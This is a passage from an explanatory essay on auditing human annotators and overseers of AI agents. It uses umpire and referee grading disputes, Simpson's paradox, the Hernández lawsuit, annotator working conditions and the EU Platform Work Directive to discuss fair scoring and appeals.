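An overseer who decides before seeing an AI's verdict is like the tennis officials, who showed no clear loss of accuracy. An overseer who mostly passes on an AI's verdict is more like the minor-league umpires, and may do worse than a beginner's training would suggest when the AI fails. A company could test for this by regularly giving overseers some cases without the AI's help. This practice might also slow the loss of accuracy, though Cho's results don't establish how much practice is enough.

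### Which mistake does the audit punish?

Raters have reason to avoid the kind of mistake that has worse consequences for them, even if they make more of the other kind as a result. Earlier examples are the annotators who had to correct any AI entry they rejected, and the basketball referees who lost playoff work for calling fouls wrongly but not for missing them.

Suppose an overseer reviews 1,000 actions, 20 of them harmful, and has the same sensitivity as rater A in the earlier example. The overseer blocks 80% of the harmful actions and 20% of the safe ones. The company then starts investigating every harmful action that gets through, and the overseer becomes more cautious.

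| | Before the investigations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions approved | 4 | 1 |
| Safe actions blocked | 196 | 475 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.68 | 1.68 |

After the investigations, the overseer is no better at recognising harm. It approves three-quarters fewer harmful actions, but it now blocks almost half of the safe ones. If the company counts only harmful approvals, it will think that mistakes have fallen by three-quarters. Blocking more safe actions may be worth it if the harm is severe, but the company should know it is making that trade. It can find out by calculating sensitivity and threshold separately.

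The opposite shift, toward approving more actions, is more dangerous. It may happen if product teams appeal blocked actions and nobody rechecks approved ones, because overseers will then hear only about their needless refusals.

Almog and colleagues' figures show how a shift like this can make review less valuable even when the total number of mistakes falls. Compared with officials who hadn't changed their calls at all, the tennis officials' response to review changed its value, per 100 close calls, by about

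1.57 × (cost of a wrong "out" call) − 0.39 × (cost of a wrong "in" call)

This assumes that correcting a mistake has no downside. The change is an improvement if the two mistakes are equally bad, but it makes things worse if a wrong "in" call is more than about four times as bad as a wrong "out" call. There's no obvious reason to think that's true in tennis. For an overseer of AI agents, though, approving a harmful action could easily be more than four times as bad as blocking a safe one, so a small rise in wrong approvals could outweigh a larger fall in wrong refusals.

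### Announced and hidden checks

Cameras track every pitch, so umpires can't take more care only on the pitches that count toward their grade. Annotators can take more care on check items than on the rest of their work if they learn to recognise them, for instance because check items are tidier than ordinary ones or appear repeatedly.

Suppose annotators are right 88% of the time on ordinary items. Suppose also that they recognise 40% of the check items, take extra care over them and get 98% of those right, while on the other check items they are right 88% of the time. Their accuracy in the audit will be 0.4 × 98% + 0.6 × 88% = 92%, so their error rate will seem to be 8% when it is really 12%.

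Rechecking a random sample of finished work prevents annotators from recognising the checks as they work, because the auditor chooses the items after the annotators have answered. If annotators do clearly better on check items than on rechecked work of the same difficulty, they are probably recognising the checks. Longer answer times on check items would be another sign.

Announced checks are still useful because they measure what raters can do when they try. A rater who does badly on both announced and hidden checks probably needs training or clearer instructions. One who does well on announced checks but badly on hidden ones has the skill, so shorter sessions or a slower pace might help more.

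Telling raters that hidden checks exist may change their work. Almog and colleagues cite an experiment in which workers changed the amount and quality of what they produced when an AI evaluated it. In another experiment they cite, people performed worse when an evaluator could see how much they relied on AI. Lee and colleagues cite research on an online work platform with a secret rating formula, where some workers experimented to raise their scores and others cut back their activity. Annotators who don't know how they are scored might similarly skip difficult items.

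A developer could measure the effect on its own annotators by introducing the checks to randomly chosen teams first and to the rest a month later. During that month, experts would recheck a random sample of finished work from both groups without knowing which group it came from. The developer should compare missed errors and false alarms separately, since a change in how readily annotators flag errors could reduce one and increase the other, leaving the total almost unchanged.

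### Learning what the grader likes

Umpires in 2025 moved toward the calls their new grades rewarded, although the official strike zone had not changed. Annotators who receive scores may likewise learn the preferences of the expert who wrote the reference answers. If that expert likes short responses, annotators can raise their scores by choosing the shorter response when unsure. A reward model trained on their labels would then learn one expert's taste, even though the labels appear to be thousands of separate judgments.

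A developer could detect this by keeping a second set of check items, with answers from a different expert, and never giving annotators feedback on it. Suppose that after two months of feedback, annotators' agreement with the first expert has risen from 80% to 88%, but their agreement with the second is still 80%. They have probably learned the first expert's preferences. If both figures have risen, the annotators may have improved, or the two experts may share the same preferences. Planted errors help to distinguish these explanations, because finding them depends much less on taste. The developer could also use matched pairs, such as two responses that differ only in padding. If annotators have begun to favour the shorter one, they have learned from the feedback to value brevity, whether or not the instructions asked for it.

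Annotators may also learn less than a developer hopes from feedback on only a few cases. Umpires mostly adjusted their calls at the edge of the strike zone where ABS had corrected them, and the adjustment had faded by the next game. If annotators respond similarly, correcting a mistake about one medical answer might make them more careful with the next few medical answers but do little for legal ones, or for their work the following week. A developer can check this by retesting annotators on similar and different items several days after the correction.

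## What if raters say the audit is unfair?

Raters can lose pay, promotion or their jobs because of an audit, so those who score badly have a motive to attack it. They may still be right, and auditors have their own motive to defend it. In 2004 Jason Karegeannes, who had operated baseball's QuesTec cameras, wrote in Baseball Prospectus that one of the system's most vocal critics was also the worst umpire he had scored. But the critic was disputing the scores, and an umpire whose correct calls the system often marked as wrong would also score badly and complain, so the low score doesn't show who was right.

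### Seven complaints and their tests

It is more useful to ask what evidence would show whether a complaint is right.

| Complaint | Test |
|---|---|
| The reference answer is wrong | New experts judge the case without seeing either answer |
| My cases were harder | Compare raters on cases of equal difficulty |
| The sample was too small | Calculate the margin of error, then add check items |
| The standard changed, or nobody told me about it | Compare the instructions the rater had with the ones the scorer used |
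| The scoring disadvantages my group | Rescore work from every group without showing who did it |
| Low pay or short time limits caused my errors | Give a random half of raters more time or money |
| A valid view was marked wrong | Ask the five questions about a disputed label |

Some of these complaints can be right even though the rater's answers were wrong. If annotators get three minutes for a job that needs six, their mistakes still damage the training data, but the developer should change the time limit rather than punish the annotators. If extra time cuts errors from 15% to 9%, a test with about 460 independent answers in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

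Hiding names won't reveal every way an audit can disadvantage a group. If the experts who wrote the reference answers don't know a dialect, they may misjudge replies in it, and annotators who speak it will then have correct ratings marked wrong. The auditor should have people who know the dialect write new reference answers for those items.

### "My cases were harder"

Suppose two raters each judge 1,000 items.

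| | Easy items | Hard items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 27 errors in 900 (3%) | 30 errors in 100 (30%) | 5.7% |
| Rater B | 10 errors in 500 (2%) | 125 errors in 500 (25%) | 13.5% |

B's overall error rate is more than twice A's, yet B did better on both kinds of item. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, and it arises here because half of B's items were hard, compared with only a tenth of A's.

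The remedy is to apply each rater's error rates to the same mix of items:

adjusted error rate = (share of easy items × error rate on easy items) + (share of hard items × error rate on hard items)

With equal numbers of easy and hard items, A's error rate is 16.5% and B's is 13.5%. With A's original mix, the rates are 5.7% and 4.3%. B has the lower error rate on any mix, but if A had been better on easy items and B on hard ones, their ranking would depend on the mix. The auditor should therefore choose the mix before seeing the results, and the best choice is usually the mix in the developer's real work.

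A significance test on the raw figures would have made matters worse, because the gap of 7.8 percentage points is about six standard errors. The auditor could rule out chance and still be wrong about which rater was better. On an equal mix of items, the adjusted gap is 3 points in B's favour, with a 95% range from about 2 points in A's favour to 8 in B's. B's complaint is justified, but the data don't establish that B is better, mainly because A judged only 100 hard items.

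The auditor also needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the rater who complained, such as other raters' error rates on the same item. If an item counted as hard whenever B got it wrong, B could excuse every mistake. Two categories, easy and hard, may still be too coarse, since B's hard items could be harder than A's. A model with a separate baseline for each item solves that if several raters have judged each one.

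Before baseball used cameras to check umpires' calls, a columnist in Baseball Prospectus pointed out that an umpire could look as though he favoured pitchers just because he happened to work with many good starting pitchers.

### The umpires against QuesTec

The umpires' union had not agreed to QuesTec when the league brought it in. According to Sports Illustrated's *Man vs. Machine* (2003), the league wanted at least 90% of an umpire's calls to match the machine's, and a lower score threatened the umpire's playoff work and even his job. The union filed a grievance, arguing that the system was not a "reasonable means to assess" umpires. Umpires also worried about the operators, who earned $100 a game and didn't need umpiring experience. Only ten ballparks had the cameras, so people suspected that umpires called games differently there.

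The league had a good case too. Under the old arrangement, the strike zone varied with the umpire and with how well the catcher received the ball. With QuesTec, an umpire could see that he habitually called strikes on pitches well outside. He could also review his calls on a disc that had a video of each pitch, the zone the operator had drawn and the machine's call. But Mills reports that some umpires never received their discs, and one said he threw his away.

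Karegeannes defended the operators. They marked the top and bottom of the zone without knowing the umpire's call or where the pitch had gone, so they couldn't use the system to settle a grudge. He added that an operator's small mistakes were as likely to help an umpire as to hurt him. This second claim is doubtful, because random errors in a reference make an accurate rater look worse. If an umpire is right on 92% of calls and the reference is wrong on 3%, with independent errors, the umpire will match the reference on only 89.5% of calls and miss the 90% target.

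Karegeannes accepted one of the umpires' complaints. Some sliders and cut fastballs clipped the front corner of the plate and finished in the opposite batter's box, and QuesTec scored them as strikes although no umpire would. QuesTec was right by the rulebook, so the dispute was about the definition of a strike, and better cameras could not have settled it. Players later made a similar complaint about curveballs in the ABS trials.

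The umpires' boldest claim was that QuesTec was wrong in at least half of its disagreements with them. The Baseball Prospectus columnist called this impossible, arguing that even a large tracking error changes the call only on pitches near the edge of the strike zone. But the claim would be true if QuesTec made as many mistakes as the umpires did. If both had the same error rate, their errors were independent, and they disagreed on 10% of pitches, each would be wrong on about 5%. Rechecking the disputed pitches was the way to test the claim.

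The settlement provided for something similar. *Three more umpires regain jobs* (Blum, 2004) reported that the league agreed to have supervisors use videotape and visits to games to evaluate any umpire whom QuesTec rated below standard. According to Mills, the league also gave umpires some leeway for measurement error and agreed not to hire or fire anyone based on the technology alone.

The union's lawyer said that after a supervisor adjusted the 2004 scores, every umpire met the standard. Either the raw scores had been unfair or the supervisor was lenient, and outsiders can't tell which without seeing the pitches. Rechecking only the low scores is a reasonable way to protect people's jobs, but it leaves mistakes in other umpires' favour uncorrected, which makes umpires as a group look more accurate than they are.

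### Ángel Hernández's lawsuit

Ángel Hernández, a Cuban-born umpire who had worked in the major leagues since 1993, sued the league in 2017. He alleged that it had discriminated against him by refusing to make him a crew chief, the leader of a four-person umpiring crew, and by leaving him out of the World Series. From 2011 to 2017, the league filled twelve permanent crew-chief posts, all with white umpires.

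In part of the case, Hernández argued that the league had deflated his year-end evaluations. The league wrote these after observers had graded umpires on forms during the season. From 2011 to 2016 Hernández received nine "Exceeds Standard" ratings on the forms but only four in the evaluations. One white umpire whom the league promoted received five on the forms and ten in the evaluations. The league replied that Joe Torre, the executive who made the decisions, doubted Hernández's leadership and handling of difficult situations. When lawyers asked Torre who determined the year-end ratings, he said he didn't know and didn't want to guess.

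In *Opinion and Order*, the trial judge, Oetken (2021), ruled for the league without a trial. In his view, a "handful of cherry-picked examples" did not establish systematic deflation, and the evaluations drew on more information than the forms. He concluded that no reasonable juror could find that the league's explanation was a pretext. His ruling addressed the strength of Hernández's evidence, not the accuracy of his ratings. An auditor would compare forms with evaluations for every umpire, though the league had so few minority umpires (about 7%, or five people, in 2013) that even a full comparison might have been inconclusive.

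The number of promotions was just as hard to interpret. The league's expert calculated a 59% to 79% chance that no minority umpire would win any of the twelve posts, and called the result "statistically meaningless". Hernández's lawyers invoked the "inexorable zero", the idea that a complete absence of minorities is itself evidence of discrimination. In *Hernandez v. Commissioner of Baseball* (2023), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit rejected that argument. It held that Hernández had to show that a particular practice caused the disparity, and that leaving promotions to one person's judgment isn't unlawful in itself.

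The expert's calculation was correct, but the test could not have detected discrimination. If each post had a 7% chance of going to a minority umpire, the chance that none of the twelve would is 0.93¹², or 42%. Even a league that refused every minority candidate would therefore have produced a result that chance could easily explain. That chance would fall below 5% only after 42 openings, which would take about 25 years at the same pace.

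The promotion figures therefore neither supported Hernández's claim nor cleared the league. Oetken acknowledged that discrimination "may be shown by other means". Athletic Business' *Ump Hernández Appeals Tossed MLB Discrimination Suit* quotes Hernández's lawyer, who said the decision hurt minorities everywhere "who seek promotions from within small pools of candidates". In 2020 the league named its first Black crew chief and its first Hispanic crew chief born outside the United States, according to Insurance Journal's *Umpire Hernandez Loses Again in Lawsuit Versus MLB* (2023). Those promotions came after the suit began, so they are weak evidence about the earlier decisions.

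An auditor of AI raters will have the same problem whenever a group has only a few members. Reporting "no significant difference" would mislead people unless the auditor also reported how large a difference the test could have missed.

### Published reviews and negotiated grades

In 2016 the National Basketball Referees Association, the referees' union, asked the NBA to stop publishing its reviews of the last two minutes of close games. NBC Sports' *Referees call for NBA to end Last Two Minute Reports* reprints its position. The union argued that the reports couldn't change a result, encouraged hostility toward referees and gave teams a way to press for better treatment. It also claimed that reviewers' comments often contradicted the league's instructions to referees. If the league kept publishing the reports, the union wanted it to name the reviewers and their qualifications, apply the same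 interpretation of the rules and let referees appeal.

The league's spokesman replied that transparency is necessary for any organisation, according to 6abc's *Referees union calls for end of NBA's 'Last Two Minute' reports*. The NBC columnist supported the union's reforms but ridiculed its statement that perfect officiating is undesirable because calling every infraction would make games unwatchable. The columnist thought a league should rewrite a rule if it doesn't want referees to enforce it as written. Labelling instructions that everyone expects annotators to ignore should also be rewritten.

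The union's objection to publicity is separate from its objection to the grades, since a league could keep accurate grades private or publish inaccurate ones. The claim about contradictory instructions is easy to check by comparing the reviewers' comments with the instructions.

In December 2017, the NBA said referees had missed two fouls on a LeBron James drive. The referees replied that they disagreed among themselves about the plays (SLAM, 2017). They also objected that the league's reports magnified an arbitrary moment in the game. Reviewing all 48 minutes, as some teams wanted (theScore, *Some NBA teams pushing for full 48-minute referee reports*), would answer the second objection but not the first. To address the disagreement, the league could have two reviewers grade each play separately and publish how often they differ.

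Baseball's umpires now negotiate how they are graded. Associated Press' *MLB, umpires reach 5-year collective bargaining agreement* describes their 2024 deal as the fifth in a row without a labour dispute. According to CBS Sports, that deal narrowed the allowance for close pitches in umpires' grades, which led them to call fewer strikes in 2025. The league said it told general managers and field managers about the change before the season.

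Because the new standard was negotiated, umpires couldn't reasonably complain that nobody had told them about it. But an agreed standard isn't always valid. Developers and annotators could agree on a tolerance so generous that it hid a bias, and both would be content with the scores.

### Rejected work and blocked accounts

Most annotators have no such agreement. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, clients can reject finished work without paying for it. A rejection also lowers the worker's approval rate, and many clients accept only workers above a cut-off such as 95%. Suppose a worker has 98 approvals from 100 tasks, and one client wrongly rejects a batch of five because its reference answer is faulty. The worker's rate drops to 93%, and they lose access to other clients' tasks that require 95%. The rejections stay on the worker's record permanently, and later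 clients can't see what caused them.

In response, the researchers Lilly Irani and Six Silberman built Turkopticon, a website and browser add-on where workers rate clients for pay, promptness, communication and fairness in rejecting work. As with challenges in baseball, these reviews can't be used to calculate the share of all decisions that were wrong, but they can warn workers about a client who rejects whole batches without explanation.

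Annotators for AI companies describe similar problems. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on American data workers by the union Communications Workers of America, lists unclear evaluation metrics, time pressure and loss of access to work among their working conditions. Since 2024, workers have also sued the data suppliers Scale AI and Surge AI in the United States, alleging that the companies misclassified them as contractors and underpaid them. The suits are not about scoring, but pay affects how long an annotator can afford to spend on each item.

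In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria against Scale AI over Outlier, its platform for more than 900,000 freelancers. The complaints allege that up to 19 trackers follow people as they work and record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds, according to *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises a Reuters report. Noyb also wants regulators to examine how the platform assigns tasks. Scale AI rejected the allegations the next day, saying it discloses its practices and contributors agree to them. Regulators had not established any wrongdoing by early November (Popular AI, *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*, 2026).

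EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) reports that noyb also alleges unanswered requests for personal data. Annotators who can't get their own records, or find out how the platform assigns tasks, can't show that their cases were harder. But an audit also needs records about raters, and raters can legitimately object if it collects too many. Start times, finish times and breaks are enough to study fatigue, so an auditor would need a specific reason to record every keystroke.

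### What European law requires

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), covers work done entirely online as well as delivery and driving. It applies when people work in the EU through a platform that uses automated systems to monitor them or make decisions about them, wherever the platform is based. Its rules on automated management protect both employees and self-employed people, including those who work for a platform through an intermediary.

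An annotator in Vienna working for an American platform would probably qualify, while one in Nairobi labelling data for a German company would not. A company that employs its own annotators or overseers, with no outside client, may not count as a platform.

If an automated system makes or supports a decision to suspend an account or refuse payment, the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can then ask for a review, and the platform must send a precise written reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end an account. Platforms must disclose the grounds for such decisions in advance, and member states must protect complainants from retaliation.

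The review rules exclude "business users", meaning people who sell goods or services to consumers through an online marketplace. The rules probably still protect annotators, since their work goes to companies.

These rights would help an annotator who fails an automated quality check. But the directive doesn't require the reviewer to be independent of the person who made the decision, or to judge the disputed work without seeing the score. A manager who glances at the score and confirms the suspension might satisfy the rule that a human must decide. If the reviewer finds a faulty reference answer, the platform must prevent similar decisions, but the directive doesn't explicitly require the platform to look for other people the same answer has already harmed.

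The rules also depend on national laws, which most countries haven't passed. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026), citing the news site EUobserver, reports that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline of 2 December 2026. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had carried out parts of the directive. In *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026), unions warn that other countries plan to weaken their existing labour laws.

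*EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reported that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not even published a draft on the eve of the deadline. A directive generally doesn't bind private companies until a country writes it into law, so most annotators in the EU can't yet rely on these rights against a platform. Other laws already give some protection. In August 2026 Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for firing drivers through automated systems.

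Simet and Bacciarelli also cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third had lost access to an app at least once because of an algorithm, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. We can't tell from the survey what share of all suspensions were mistaken, because workers who never got their accounts back may have been harder to reach. But if the answers are accurate, mistakes were common enough to make a review worthwhile.

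### A fair procedure

Suppose a company suspends annotators whose error rate on check items is above 10%, and one annotator gets 6 of 50 wrong, or 12%. The company should have told annotators before the work began which instructions applied, how it would score their work and what error rate would lead to suspension. It doesn't have to reveal which items are checks.

The annotator should then be able to see the six items, their own answers, the reference answers and the reasons for them. Otherwise, they could only say that the score seems wrong. Here, the annotator disputes two of the six.

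Two experts who had no part in the original scoring should judge the disputed items without knowing the annotator's answers, the reference answers or who complained. The company can mix in undisputed items so that the experts can't tell which ones are under appeal. If both experts give the same answers as the annotator on the two disputed items, the error rate falls to 4 in 50, or 8%, and the annotator passes. If the experts disagree about an item and the instructions don't settle it, the company should drop that item from everyone's score.

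A correction should reach everyone the mistake affected. Suppose 200 annotators answered one of those items and 60 gave the answer that the company wrongly marked as an error, but only three complained. All 60 should get the correction. The other 140 matched a wrong reference answer, so the company should count their answers as errors when it estimates how accurate its labels are, though it may decide not to penalise them.

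The company should also state the uncertainty before it imposes any penalty. Even if all six errors stood, the 95% range for this annotator's true error rate would be about 6% to 24%. An annotator whose true rate is 8%, which is within the limit, has about a one-in-five chance of making six or more errors in 50 items. Giving the annotator more check items would be a better response than a suspension.

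The procedure uses up check items and experts' time. Once an annotator has seen a check item and its answer, other annotators may hear about it, so the company should retire the item. If 20 annotators appeal and each sees ten different items, the company loses 200 items. At 15 minutes an item, one expert would need 50 hours to write replacements, and having two experts judge all the old items again would take a total of 100 hours. The company would lose fewer items if it showed annotators only the ones they got wrong. An independent reviewer could inspect the rest in confidence, much as the EU directive lets courts order a platform to disclose confidential evidence while protecting it.

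Some annotators will appeal everything. A company could give each annotator a few appeals and, as in baseball, take one away only when it fails. But annotators who fear losing work may be even more reluctant to appeal than players are. To rely less on appeals, the company can automatically recheck any item on which several usually accurate annotators disagree with the reference answer. This is inexpensive and helps annotators who never appeal, though it will miss an item if most annotators make the same mistake as the reference answer.

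Appeals also take time, which matters most for overseers. If an overseer seems to be approving harmful actions, the company may need to move them to other work at once. It can do that on weaker evidence than it would need to dismiss them, provided that, until the review is over, it keeps paying them and doesn't record the move as a finding against them.
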